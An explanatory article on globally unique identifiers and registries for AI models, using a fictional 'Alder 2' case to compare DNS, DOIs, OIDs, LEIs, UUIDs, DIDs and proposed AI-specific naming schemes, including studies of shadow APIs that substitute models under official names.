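# Globally unique identifiers and registries for AI models, datasets and audit results

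## What identifiers and registries do

An identifier is a string of characters that refers to exactly one object within a stated scope. A registry is a maintained record of identifiers, what each one refers to and who is responsible for it. Aircraft have tail numbers and books have ISBNs, both recorded in registries, but most AI models have only the names their developers chose. As of October 2026, no worldwide scheme appears to give each model, dataset and audit result its own identifier. Developers do keep catalogues, several governments keep registries, and researchers have proposed more ambitious systems.

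The lack of a unique identifier becomes a practical problem when several documents use the same name. If an audit report, an incident report and a download page all refer to a model as "Alder 2", readers may not be able to tell whether it is the same model.

Alder 2 and the organisations in this example are fictional. A developer, Northfield, trains the model and in March releases its weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) for download, at 16 bits per number. Northfield also offers Alder 2 through an API, which lets customers send requests to the model without holding the weights. Quayside, a hosting company, downloads the weights and quantizes them, storing each number in about 4 bits so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. Quayside then sells access to its copy under the same name. A hospital uses Quayside's service to build a tool that drafts discharge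 summaries. In April an auditor tests Alder 2 through Northfield's API and publishes a good result. Some months later the hospital's tool leaves a drug allergy out of a summary, and the hospital files an incident report that names Alder 2.

Nobody has lied, but the same name refers to three different things. On the download page it means a set of 16-bit files, in the audit report it means whatever Northfield's API was running in April, and in the incident report it means a 4-bit copy inside a hospital's software. The quantization or the hospital's software may have contributed to the error, but the name doesn't help anyone find out whether either did. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a study of how to audit model services from the outside, found that outputs can reveal when a provider has substituted a 4-bit copy for the 16-bit original, depending on the model and the test prompts.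 A detectable difference in outputs doesn't necessarily mean a difference in safety, but an auditor who tested only the original cannot rule one out.

### Names, namespaces and records

A name is whatever people call a thing, but an identifier belongs to a namespace, a set of strings in which somebody prevents duplicates. In Northfield's catalogue the string `alder-2` can have only one meaning, though a furniture maker can use the same string for a table. GO FAIR, an initiative that promotes good practice in sharing research data, gives the real example of 163483, which is one man's undergraduate student number, a database number for a cow protein and a part number for a Singer sewing machine. All three are valid local identifiers. A global identifier is a string that nobody anywhere can reuse for something else. People usually make one by attaching a local string to something that is already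 unique, as internet domain names, the DOIs of scholarly articles and the LEI codes of companies all do in some form. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (2023) proposes a shared international record of AI operators and their systems, with unique identifiers for both.

Resolution means looking up an identifier to get its current record, and the facts in that record are called metadata. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers such a lookup. A customer sends a model identifier and gets back a unique ID, a display name (such as "Claude Sonnet 4") and a release date. Government registries hold other kinds of metadata because they serve other purposes. *AI Model Registries* (2024) describes one in New York City for algorithmic tools that city agencies use, one in China that deals largely with effects on public opinion, and one in the European Union for high-risk uses.

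A lookup cannot by itself provide the binding, which is the evidence that links an identifier to a particular object, event or party. The hospital can look up "Alder 2" in Northfield's catalogue and read an accurate description of the model, but it still won't know whether that model wrote the discharge summary.

### Unique, persistent and false

GO FAIR requires a good identifier to be globally unique and persistent. An identifier keeps resolving only as long as an organisation pays to maintain the lookup. Model names can be short-lived. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company removed two image models, `dall-e-2` and `dall-e-3`, from its API on May 12, 2026, and its *Deprecations* page lists three more image model names for shutdown on December 1, 2026. A reader who finds `dall-e-2` in an old report can no longer call the model through OpenAI's API, and can learn what it was only if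 OpenAI or someone else keeps a record.

An identifier can meet both conditions while its record is wrong. If Quayside registered its 4-bit copy under a new global identifier and entered "16-bit" in the precision field, the identifier would be unique and might resolve for decades, but its record would mislead everyone who used it. Such small errors are easy to build in. Anthropic's lookup may return a placeholder "epoch" value when the release date is unknown, which by computing convention is usually January 1, 1970. That date is obviously wrong, but a wrong precision or parent model would be much harder to spot.

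A correct record can also be attached to the wrong object. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a DOI is unique and persistent, yet there is no reliable way to verify a claim that an object is the one the DOI refers to. For AI models, that claim usually comes from a company selling access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini to customers who find the official service too expensive or unavailable in their country. Customers enter the official model identifier, so the identifier itself is valid. The researchers tested 24 endpoints, each a model name at a particular service, by comparing their answers to chosen prompts with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) failed the test. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions,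 Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the shadow services.

A drop in accuracy shows that a service does not reproduce the official model, but not why. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model's fingerprint as support for substitution, not proof. They audited three of the 17 services they had identified and do not extend the endpoint results to the rest. *KBF* (2026), which tests factual recall near the limits of what a model knows, found 7 of 28 shadow endpoints inconsistent with the model they were supposed to offer. The two rates differ too much to establish the true frequency, but both are too high for a valid model name to count as evidence of which model is running.

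### Five levels of naming

Even with honest records, the parties have to agree on what kind of thing they are naming, and for an AI system there are at least five possibilities.

| Level | What the identifier refers to | In the Alder case | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | All versions under one name | Alder 2 | Size, training, precision |
| Snapshot | One model with its weights fixed at one moment | Northfield's March release | File format, serving software |
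| Weight file | One exact sequence of bytes | Quayside's 4-bit file | Everything outside the file |
| Deployed system | A model with its software, instructions and settings | The hospital's discharge tool | Users and their inputs |
| Running instance | One session with its own history | The session that dropped the allergy | Very little |

A snapshot is easy to confuse with a weight file. Northfield could save its March release in two file formats, and the two files would contain different bytes but the same weights, so they would be the same snapshot. Quantization changes the weights, so Quayside's quantized copy is a derivative, a model made from another model, with its own snapshot and weight file.

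In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and host. They separate claims about a model family, a named variant and a checkpoint, their word for the exact released weights. A claim about a checkpoint requires direct evidence about the weights. In their sample from late 2025, 24 of 29 hosting companies offered at least one DeepSeek model, and customers kept using older versions after newer ones came out, so the family name covered several models in use at the same time. They define the service a customer buys by eight items: the version label, the provider, the interface protocol, the amount of text the service accepts, the price, the speed, the reliability and the time of measurement. A model name covers only the version label. The researchers belong to the team behind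 AI Ping, which routes requests between providers and supplied the data, so they have an interest in finding that providers differ, but the distinction between family, variant and checkpoint does not depend on their measurements.

Deployed systems tend to be identified by product names. *AICat* (2025), a proposal for cataloguing AI systems, lists the information that goes into the EU's database of high-risk systems, where the naming fields are the system's trade name and an additional reference. Both fields could be correct for the hospital's tool without showing which model weights it contains.

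The running instance has the least settled boundaries. Chan and colleagues treat it as roughly one user's chat session, though by their definition regenerating a reply also starts a new instance. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI agent that launches seventeen copies of itself to repair a home internet connection, with help from other companies' models. They conclude that nobody has a reliable way to decide whether the original and its copies count as one agent or eighteen.

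An alias, a name that its owner can point to a different snapshot over time, blurs these levels. For example, four entries in the OpenAI changelog between May and August 2026 announce a release or an update of OpenAI's `chat-latest`. The rule for choosing its target also changed, from the "latest Instant model currently used in ChatGPT" in May to the latest model available in ChatGPT to Plus and Pro subscribers by August. Another alias, `gpt-5.6`, looks like the name of a whole family but routes requests to one member of it, `gpt-5.6-sol`. OpenAI's *Models* catalogue lists `chatgpt-image-latest`, despite its name, as the "Previous image model used in ChatGPT."

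A model identifier's form does not show whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same form, is a fixed snapshot whose weights and configuration Anthropic does not update. One snapshot can also have several identifiers. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` on Anthropic's own API is `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0` on Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic also warns that, even for a fixed snapshot, it may change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the weights, sometimes with small effects on behaviour.

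Suppose that Northfield's `alder-2` is also an alias. It pointed to the March snapshot when the auditor used it in April, but Northfield moved it to a newer one in June. Anyone who repeats the audit in July with the same string tests a different model. Quayside made its 4-bit copy from the March weights, so the audit has some bearing on the hospital's tool, through a common parent. But nobody can know that unless someone recorded the snapshot.

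### Assigned and content-derived identifiers

Every identifier described so far is assigned, meaning that an authority or a holder chose it and recorded what it refers to. Assigned identifiers work at any level, including for things that have no bytes, such as a company. Their weakness is that only the record links them to the object. A content-derived identifier is computed from the object's bytes, usually with a cryptographic hash. Two people with the same file will compute the same string without asking anyone, and nobody can make that string refer to a different file without being noticed.

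Registries are still needed when models have hashes. Comparing the hashes of Quayside's and Northfield's files doesn't reveal that one model came from the other, so someone has to record it. The hospital only sends requests to a service, so it has no file to hash. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which model providers can use under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, has a field for a unique identifier, such as "Llama 3.1-405B", and the public versions it covers. Another field is for evidence of authenticity where available, such as a hash if the provider distributes files or a web address if it runs a service. The address is much weaker evidence because it shows where requests go but not which weights process them.

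### Who needs the names

Regulators need to know which model a document covers and whose model it is. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) recognises that a party who modifies a model may become the provider of the modified version, with documentation commitments that cover only the modification. Applying this to a case like Quayside's would require a way to distinguish Quayside's modification from Northfield's original model. Signatories also commit to keeping earlier versions of their documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. Those records will be of little use unless the identifiers in them can still be matched to the right models throughout that period.

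Downstream developers, such as the hospital's software team, want to run the same model they tested. OpenAI recommends `gpt-5.6-sol` over `chat-latest` for products in regular use. Developers also want to know when a provider changes a model. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of model services, compares an endpoint's output probabilities on 1,024 fixed prompts with those of the original developer's service, and flags any endpoint that scores below 95 out of 100 as quantized or modified. It does not penalise a provider that discloses the change in the product name, such as with the suffix "FP8". Quayside could have avoided much of the confusion with such a suffix. Under the EU form, providers give both developers and regulators the model's name and its parent models, but the authenticity evidence is intended only for the regulators.

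An auditor's finding applies to what the auditor tested, so the report has to identify the snapshot, settings and date precisely enough for a reader to compare them with another deployment. Incident investigators start from a harm and trace it to a session, then to a system, a model and a responsible party. Arbel and colleagues phrase the first question as "Which AI Did It?", and they use "thin" identification to mean tying an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. In the Alder case, the hospital has the session logs, Quayside knows which file it served, and Northfield knows which snapshot the file came from. An investigator needs identifiers that match across all three sets of records.

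Researchers are perhaps the most exposed, because their papers often identify the model they used only by name. Zhang and colleagues found that 187 papers had used the 17 shadow APIs, and 116 of those papers had passed peer review. In their tests, harmfulness scores on these services ranged from somewhat below the official model's score to nearly twice that score. A safety result obtained through a shadow API may therefore understate or exaggerate the risk of the model named in the paper, and readers can't detect the problem by looking up the model's identifier.

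## How hierarchical, delegated identifiers work

Northfield, Quayside and the hospital each keep their own records and have no reason to consult each other before naming something, so two of them could give different things the same name. Libraries, banks and internet engineers solved this problem with a hierarchy. The authority at the top, called the root, gives each issuer a prefix that no other issuer may use. The issuer can then assign as many names as it likes under that prefix. Handing over the right to issue names in this way is called delegation.

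### From prefix to record

Suppose AI models had such a system. In this fictional example, the root reserves the prefix `50` for one issuer, Eastgate, and `51` for another, Marram. For each prefix, it stores the issuer's name and the address of the issuer's lookup server.

Northfield asks Eastgate for an identifier for the March snapshot of Alder 2. Eastgate picks a suffix it has never used, `k4v9t2mx`, and the full identifier is `ai:50/k4v9t2mx`. The label `ai:` shows which system the string belongs to. Nothing in the string refers to Northfield, Alder or March.

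Eastgate then publishes a record that names Northfield as the holder, describes the object as the March snapshot at 16 bits per number, and links to the download page. The record must make clear whether the identifier refers to the model or to a page about the model. FAIR Cookbook's *Unique, persistent identifiers*, a guide for people who manage research data, gives the example of the protein database UniProt, which uses one web address for the protein P38398 and another for the page that describes it.

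Later, an investigator finds `ai:50/k4v9t2mx` in Quayside's logs and resolves it. The investigator's software splits the string at the slash and queries the root to find which server handles `50`. It then requests `k4v9t2mx` from that server and gets the record. Software usually stores the root's answer for a while, so the next lookup under `50` can go directly to Eastgate. The people who run the root don't need to know that Alder 2 exists.

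### Why nobody has to approve each name

Only one issuer holds each prefix, so two objects can have the same full identifier only if that issuer assigns the same suffix twice. It can prevent this by checking its own list. Marram might choose `k4v9t2mx` for Quayside's 4-bit copy, but `ai:51/k4v9t2mx` is a different string. The same argument applies if Eastgate reserves `50.217` for a large developer that wants to choose its own suffixes, and to any number of further levels. The International DOI Foundation's *Numbering* (2017), a chapter of the DOI handbook, gives the same reason why DOIs need no central allocation.

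This reasoning holds only if software can tell where the prefix ends and everyone agrees on when two strings are the same. The slash marks the end of the prefix. Without it, prefix `5` with suffix `01` and prefix `50` with suffix `1` would both produce `501`. DOIs ignore case, so once `10.123/ABC` is registered, the system rejects `10.123/AbC`. Accented letters are harder to compare. ISO's *Information and documentation — Digital object identifier system* (2025), the current international standard for DOIs, warns that "Á" can be stored either as one character or as an A followed by a separate accent.

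Issuers must also never reuse a suffix. An internet domain name is unique at any given moment but not over time, because somebody else can register it if its holder stops paying for it. An audit report that identified a model by a domain name could therefore end up pointing to a stranger's website.

One object can still have several identifiers under delegation. Northfield could register the March snapshot with both Eastgate and Marram, and both identifiers would be valid. The International DOI Foundation recommends one DOI per object but allows more. This is a weakness for incident reporting, because someone who searches for one of Alder 2's identifiers would miss the reports that use the other. Issuers can prevent duplicates only by searching one another's records before they issue a name, which brings back some of the coordination that delegation was meant to avoid.

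### Domain names

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as `www.example.com` into the numerical addresses of computers. Its hierarchy runs from right to left. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the root, which lists fewer than 2,000 top-level domains such as `com`. The company Verisign runs `com` and keeps the list of names directly beneath it, including `example.com`. The holder of `example.com` can create `www.example.com`, or any other name ending in `.example.com`, without asking anyone.

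A lookup follows the same path. The user's software, or a server acting for it, queries a root server to find the servers for `com`, then a `com` server to find the holder's server for `example.com`, and finally the holder's server to get the address of `www.example.com`.

Under most top-level domains, anyone can register any unclaimed name for a yearly fee, though a few, such as `gov`, restrict who can register. The holder of `northfield.com` might have no connection with Northfield. DNS is also designed to find computers, so a lookup usually returns only a server's address, with no description of what the server holds. A developer could still build model identifiers from web addresses under its own domain, and they would be globally unique for as long as the developer kept paying for the domain.

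### Handles and DOIs

The Handle System, which dates from the early 1990s, separates an object's name from its location. A handle leads to a record containing the object's current web address. When the object moves, its holder updates the record and the handle stays the same. A DOI is a handle that follows extra rules. The DONA Foundation, which administers the Handle System's root, has reserved the prefix `10` for the DOI Foundation (called the International DOI Foundation in older documents).

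The DOI Foundation gives prefixes under `10` to organisations called registration agencies. According to the Foundation's *DOI Namespace Allocation Approach*, an agency can register names under its own prefix or give each customer a separate one. In `10.1000/182`, the DOI handbook's identifier, `1000` stands for the Foundation and `182` for the handbook. Since 2022 the standard has also let the Foundation admit existing handle prefixes that don't begin with `10`.

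Before an object gets a DOI, the customer has to supply enough metadata to distinguish it from others. The object can be almost anything, including a novel, one edition of it or a single paragraph. The DOI Foundation has no rule on when a changed object needs a new DOI, and leaves that to the agencies. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* advises assigning a new one if the change is substantial or if people need to identify both versions. By that advice, Quayside's 4-bit copy should have its own identifier.

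Most people resolve a DOI through the website doi.org, which redirects them to the address in the record. *Namespace Registration for Digital Object Identifier (DOI)* (Jessop, 2023) reports about 275 million DOIs in total and about 12 billion lookups a year. A browser has to find doi.org through DNS first, so in practice a DOI depends on both the DOI and DNS hierarchies.

Anyone can resolve a DOI free of charge, but registering one costs money. The DOI Foundation's *The Community* gives a membership fee of $35,000 a year, which its board can reduce to $11,500, and an organisation has to become a member before it can apply to be a registration agency. The agencies' customers pay far less. Crossref (2026), the agency that serves many scholarly publishers, charges members from $200 a year plus a one-time fee for each DOI, which Crossref's *Fee update* lists as $1.00 for a journal article and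 $0.06 for a dataset. A developer that can afford to train a large model could easily afford to register it, but registering a million evaluation results at the dataset rate would cost $60,000. DataCite, which registers DOIs for research data, has dropped per-DOI fees from its standard price list and relies on membership fees instead.

### Object identifiers

An object identifier (OID) is a path of numbers through a tree whose top level belongs to two standards bodies, ISO and the International Telecommunication Union. Whoever holds a number can create more numbers beneath it. For example, the path `1.3.6.1.4.1.9` leads to the network equipment maker Cisco, which can number its own products from there. IANA, the part of ICANN that keeps registers of internet numbers, assigned the final `9`. It assigns these numbers for free and asks for little more than a name and contact details.

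The `6` in that path stands for the US Department of Defense, which funded the early internet. The department no longer runs this part of the tree, but nobody can remove its number without changing every identifier below it. A registry for AI models would have the same problem if it built its hierarchy around today's companies or ministries.

Most software never looks up an OID, because programmers write its meaning into the code. Programs that read digital certificates, for example, treat `2.5.4.3` as the label for a name. A lookup service has been specified, but an issuer can create OIDs without publishing anything about them. This arrangement works for a fixed list of technical fields that every programmer can find in a standard. It would not work well for models, because an investigator who found an unfamiliar OID in a log might have no way to learn which model it meant.

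### Legal Entity Identifiers and their check digits

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) identifies companies and other organisations, mainly in financial transactions. A committee of financial regulators oversees the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which accredits LEI issuers. According to GLEIF's *ISO 17442 the LEI code structure*, each entity has only one LEI, linked to information verified against authoritative local sources. Company registers are the usual example. Issuers must therefore check whether an entity already has an LEI before issuing a new one.

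Companies pay for their own legal entity identifiers (LEIs). LEI Code Australia's *ISO 17442*, a seller's page, advertises a price of 75 Australian dollars a year. Companies pay largely because they have to. EU Verifier's *Global · GLEIF*, an unofficial lookup site, lists several European financial regulations that require an LEI. AI developers face no similar pressure to buy identifiers for their models.

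An LEI has 20 characters. The first four identify the issuer, the next 14 identify the entity, and the last two are check digits, which help software catch typing errors. Because the prefix always has four characters, the code needs no slash. The check digits for an invented code that begins `9999004K70Q2581M36` come from a short calculation:

1. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. Here K becomes 20, Q becomes 26 and M becomes 22, which gives 999900420702625812236.
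2. Append "00" to get N = 99990042070262581223600.
3. Divide N by 97. The remainder is 66.
4. Subtract the remainder from 98. The check digits are 98 − 66 = 32, and the full code is `9999004K70Q2581M3632`.

To test a code, software converts the letters in all 20 characters to numbers and divides the result by 97. A correct code leaves a remainder of 1, because adding the check digits to N gives a number 98 more than a multiple of 97. If a clerk swaps two characters and types `9999004K07Q2581M3632`, the remainder is 52 and the software rejects the code. GLEIF's *Introducing the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)* gives a real example, the foundation's own code, 506700GE1G29325QX363. For that code, N leaves a remainder of 35, so the check digits are 98 − 35 = 63.

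The invented code passes the test even though nobody issued it, and so would about one in 97 random strings of the right form. Check digits can help detect typing errors, but confirming that a code exists requires a lookup. The DOI system deliberately has no built-in check digits, though an agency can add them. The film and television registry EIDR calculates a check character from the suffix alone, because a mistake in the prefix would probably send the request to the wrong system anyway.

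### Control, checks and costs

| System | Who controls the root | Who issues | Checks before issue | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | ICANN coordinates it | Operators of top-level domains, usually through retailers; holders create names below their own | Usually only that the name is free | The holder, usually every year |
| Handle and DOI | DONA Foundation for handles; DOI Foundation for prefix `10` | For DOIs, registration agencies and their customers | An unused suffix and a sufficient description | Customers pay agencies, which pay the DOI Foundation |
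| OID | ISO and the International Telecommunication Union | Any body that holds a number in the tree | Varies by branch; often only contact details | Free from IANA; some other bodies charge |
| LEI | GLEIF, under a committee of regulators | Accredited issuers | The entity's details against local sources, and any existing LEI | The entity, usually every year |

Only the LEI system routinely checks the applicant's claims against an outside source, which is possible because governments already keep company registers. No equivalent register exists for AI models, so an issuer like Eastgate would have to inspect the model or trust the developer's claims. The DOI rules would not stop a false entry, because they require a description but no proof that it is true.

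The systems can also be combined. Eastgate's record for the model `ai:50/k4v9t2mx` could include the LEI of Northfield, the company responsible for the model. The LEI would distinguish Northfield from every other company with that name.

### Identifiers that need no authority

A universally unique identifier (UUID) is a 128-bit number that any computer can generate on its own. In the common random version, 122 bits are random and the other six are fixed. The system relies on two computers being very unlikely to generate the same number.

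Among n identifiers there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^122. The probability of at least one match is therefore roughly n²/(2·2^122), as long as the result is small. For a billion identifiers, this is 10^18 divided by about 10^37, or roughly 10^-19. FAIR Cookbook gives a probability of one in a billion for 103 trillion UUIDs, which agrees with the formula.

Duplicate UUIDs are more likely to come from copying than from chance. If Northfield stored a UUID inside its weight file, Quayside's conversion software might copy it into the 4-bit version, and two different models would then share an identifier. The formula doesn't protect against this or against a faulty random number generator.

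A UUID also has no resolution service and no accountable issuer, so an investigator who finds one in a log has nowhere to look it up, and no organisation has a duty to correct a false description attached to it. One remedy is to use a UUID as the suffix under a delegated prefix. Eastgate could then generate suffixes on many computers without checking them against each other, and the prefix would still lead to Eastgate's records. FAIR Cookbook describes this approach for web addresses and warns people to use only a namespace they own, since the real owner might later use the same address for something else.

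Decentralized identifiers (DIDs), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, can still be resolved but don't require a central issuer. A DID consists of `did:`, a method name and a string defined by that method. It resolves to a document that usually lists public keys, and the holder proves control of the DID by signing a message with the matching private key. In the `did:key` method, software computes the identifier from a public key. In `did:web`, the document is on a website, so the identifier depends on DNS. Other methods use a blockchain.

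With a DID, Northfield could sign a statement that it trained Alder 2, and anyone could check that the signature came from whoever controls the DID. But an impostor could also create a DID and call itself Northfield. Somebody still has to vouch for the link between the key and the company, which is much the same job an LEI issuer does.

### Meaningful and opaque names

A reader can learn something about an object from the name `alder-2` but nothing from `k4v9t2mx`, which is why strings like the second are called opaque. Developers prefer names like `alder-2` because they can remember them, type them correctly and notice when a settings file contains the wrong one. Mistakes are much harder to see in an opaque string, which is a good argument for check digits.

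The drawback of a meaningful name is that it can become false. If Northfield sold Alder 2 to another company, an identifier such as `northfield/alder-2` would mislead readers about who was responsible for the model. The new owner would want to change it, but that would break the link to every old audit and incident report. A name can also go out of date quickly under the same owner. OpenAI's `chatgpt-image-latest`, for example, now refers to the previous image model.

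For this reason the International DOI Foundation calls a DOI a "dumb number" and says that its prefix is not evidence of who owns or manages the object today. The original registrant's code stays in the DOI, even though that registrant may have had no role for years. Agencies can't ask for a memorable prefix because they receive blocks of sequential numbers with no special meaning, according to the Foundation's *Defining a Prefix Allocation Policy*.

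AI models should probably have both an opaque identifier and a display name. Audit reports and logs would use `ai:50/k4v9t2mx`, and its record would contain the display name "Alder 2", which Northfield could change without affecting the identifier. Software could store the identifier and show people the display name. This fails if people copy only the display name into their reports, as they do now.

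### Persistence as a service

John Kunze of the University of California and Channing Rodgers of the US National Library of Medicine proposed the Archival Resource Key (ARK) in 2001, partly because they were dissatisfied with existing systems. They argued that persistence is purely a matter of service, meaning the upkeep of records and lookups, and that no string format can guarantee it.

The ARK's design follows from this view. In `ark:53355/cl010066723`, from the Louvre's collection, `53355` identifies the organisation that first assigned the name and the rest identifies the item. A web address can go in front, but it isn't part of the identifier, so another organisation can take over the service under a different address. If a user adds `?info` to the end, the server should return a description of the item and a statement of what the current provider promises to maintain. Prefixes such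 as `53355` are free. FamilySearch, a genealogy organisation, reports about 15 billion ARKs.

The DOI's own operators, such as Jessop, largely attribute its persistence to the system's social infrastructure, policies and agreements. Each registration agency signs a contract under which another agency will receive its records if it stops maintaining them. A DOI can still lead to a dead page when a publisher moves an article and forgets to update the record.

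Kunze and Rodgers are right that syntax can't make an identifier last, but it can make one fail sooner. If an identifier contains a company name, a server address or a version label, somebody will have a reason to change it when that information changes. An opaque string removes that reason, but it still lasts only if somebody keeps paying to maintain it.

Payment is hard to arrange because a registry usually collects much of its money when it issues a name but has to maintain the record indefinitely. Crossref gets about 60% of its revenue from one-time registration fees, so new records help to pay for the upkeep of old ones. This has worked for Crossref, which reports a growing number of records and in 2023 reached its target of holding a year's operating expenses in reserve. A registry for AI models would have fewer customers, and some would probably go out of business while their models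 were still in use. If Eastgate depended on a yearly fee from Northfield, the record for Alder 2 could disappear when the hospital's investigator needed it.

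## Proposed identifier schemes for AI models

Eastgate, the issuer that registered Alder 2 in the example above, is fictional, and there is no agreement on who should issue identifiers for real models. Written proposals variously give the role to governments, non-profit organisations, hosting platforms and the developers themselves, and hosting platforms already name millions of models.

### Government offices as issuers

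*Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, by Warren Buckley and colleagues, proposes the scheme that comes closest to being worldwide. A Global AI Technical Foundation would oversee the allocation of identifiers and maintain a shared data model, which defines what facts a record can hold and in what form. An AI office in each jurisdiction would register the companies that operate AI systems, allocate identifiers to the companies and their systems, and keep the register. The offices would fund and govern the foundation, which would have no say in their policies.

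The precedent for delegated issuing is the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), whose global foundation leaves issuing to local organisations. An AI office could likewise delegate the issuing of model identifiers, as the EU's AI Office might to national offices.

A system would have the same identifier in every register. Buckley and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary registers of hiring software, where systems have IDs such as A764 and B766. Each office chooses which tests to require, so the entries for one system can differ between registers. One office might publish how strongly race and postcode influence a system's decisions, while another requires a different test. An employer could look up the same ID in both registers and combine the results. The researchers point to XBRL as a way to keep the records compatible. It is a format for company filings in which jurisdictions add their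 own fields to a common core.

The proposal covers models as well as finished products, so Alder 2 and the hospital's discharge tool could each have an identifier, and the tool's record could point to the model's. But it has no rule for when a changed model needs a new identifier. If Quayside could register its 4-bit copy under Alder 2's identifier, both models would share one government-backed identifier and the original confusion would return.

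An AI office would have no equivalent of the company registers that LEI issuers check, so it would rely mainly on what the operator submits. Buckley and colleagues also suggest automated assessments, where the office's server sends questions to the model and records the answers. The answers show how the model behaved during the test, but not whether customers get the same model afterwards.

The AI offices may not last. Buckley and colleagues compare seven sets of enacted, proposed or abandoned rules and find an AI office in four of them, those of the EU, the UK, the US and Canada, but they list the US and Canadian measures as rescinded. If an office closed, nobody would maintain its identifiers, and the proposal makes no provision for a successor. They argue that work on the technical framework can begin now because it doesn't depend on any particular law. That may be true of the design work,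 but a foundation that gets its money and its governors from AI offices can't operate until several of them exist.

### Developers as issuers

Developers could also name their own models. Messous (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a way to do this without a new authority. An Entity Attestation Token is a signed set of statements about a device or program. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, published the format in 2025. Messous, who works at Huawei, adds fields to the token for AI agents, which are programs that use models to carry out tasks with little supervision.

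The first new field, `ai-model-id`, holds a URN, a name made up of `urn:`, a namespace and a further string. The draft reserves `urn:ietf:ai:model:` for reference models that a future standard might define. It advises everyone else to use their own namespace, based on a domain name, an IANA enterprise number (Cisco's is `9`) or a UUID, "to avoid central coordination".

An enterprise number would probably be more reliable than a domain name or a UUID. It doesn't need renewing the way a domain name does, and unlike a UUID, it can be traced to the organisation that holds it.

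The second field, `ai-model-hash`, holds a cryptographic hash of the model's weights and architecture. Suppose the hospital ran Alder 2 on its own computers, and its patient-records database admitted only software that used the March snapshot. The database would send the hospital's platform a random number. The platform would reply with a signed token containing that number, the model's identifier and its hash, and the database would compare the hash with the one on its approved list. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old token. In Messous's design, trusted hardware and the system software above it measure the model, so the check doesn't rely on the agent's own report. If somebody had loaded Quayside's 4-bit file, the hash would differ and the database would refuse access, even though the model's name was correct.

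An agent that uses several models would list an identifier and a hash for each. If one model fails the check, the verifier has to reject the whole token unless its policy exempts minor components.

In the Alder case, though, the hospital has no weights to hash. For closed or remotely hosted models, the token can carry only the identifier, which the verifier matches against a statement from the provider, called an endorsement. The check then depends on the provider being truthful, and the shadow APIs described earlier also accepted valid model names.

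The IETF's document tracker lists this Internet-Draft, by Messous, Morand and Liu, as an individual submission outside any of the IETF's publication streams, so it is not an adopted standard. In the February 2026 version, the sections on security and privacy considerations are empty, and the draft only requests that IANA register the new fields. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months, and this one's stated expiry date was August 27, 2026. Many drafts never advance beyond this stage. An earlier one that Messous cites, the IETF's *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, is no longer active.

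### Names for agents

Other proposals name the agent and treat the model as a detail in its record, if they mention it at all.

*NANDA Adaptive Resolver* (Zinky, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) proposes hierarchical names such as `ual:nanda.mit.edu:lab15:robot42`. The domain name `nanda.mit.edu` identifies the root server, `lab15` is a zone that another server can manage, and `robot42` is the agent. The scheme uses a domain name because an official URN namespace must be registered with IANA, an obstacle the Messous draft does not address. Each namespace handles its own registrations without an outside organisation or government, and others trust its names according to its reputation.

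These names would do little to identify a model. Zinky and colleagues deliberately leave out version numbers, so an owner can replace an agent's model without changing the agent's name. The lookup can also give callers different addresses depending on where they are and how busy the network is. Two auditors who tested `robot42` from different continents could reach different deployments, and they could not tell from the name whether those deployments ran the same model.

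*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes more clearly between identifying an agent and identifying its model. Each agent has its own decentralized identifier (DID), with a hash of the model's weights recorded as one of its attributes. The paper calls the hash a "partial identifier" because any number of agents can run the same release. An investigator could use the hash to find every agent built on a faulty model, and the DID to identify the one that caused the harm.

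A blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, would replace a central root. Ramil and colleagues argue that a central issuer suits agents badly because operators copy and retire agents at machine speed, on platforms that don't trust one another. This is a good argument for agents, but it is weaker for models because new ones appear less often. Northfield may start thousands of sessions in a minute, but it releases new snapshots rarely enough to register each one.

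The hash is also hard to check once an agent is running, because the design keeps the weights private. Ramil and colleagues therefore monitor the agent's behaviour for signs of a different model. In their worked example, response times average 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15, and the system raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations (45 milliseconds) from the average. Response time is weak evidence of which model is running, since a slow network could cause a false alarm and a substitute of similar speed would go undetected. The researchers acknowledge both kinds of error and recommend monitoring more traits.

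The paper also presents the hash as a way to stop relying on third parties, but its architecture includes "trusted third parties", such as auditors and model vendors, to confirm a model's integrity. Someone still has to state that a given hash belongs to Alder 2. The paper lists existing software that could support the scheme but reports no implementation.

*AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes identifiers for AI systems that write research papers. The scheme is based on ORCID, the registry that gives human researchers permanent identifiers. Each AICID must be linked to the ORCID of a person who is accountable for the system, and its record includes the underlying model and version.

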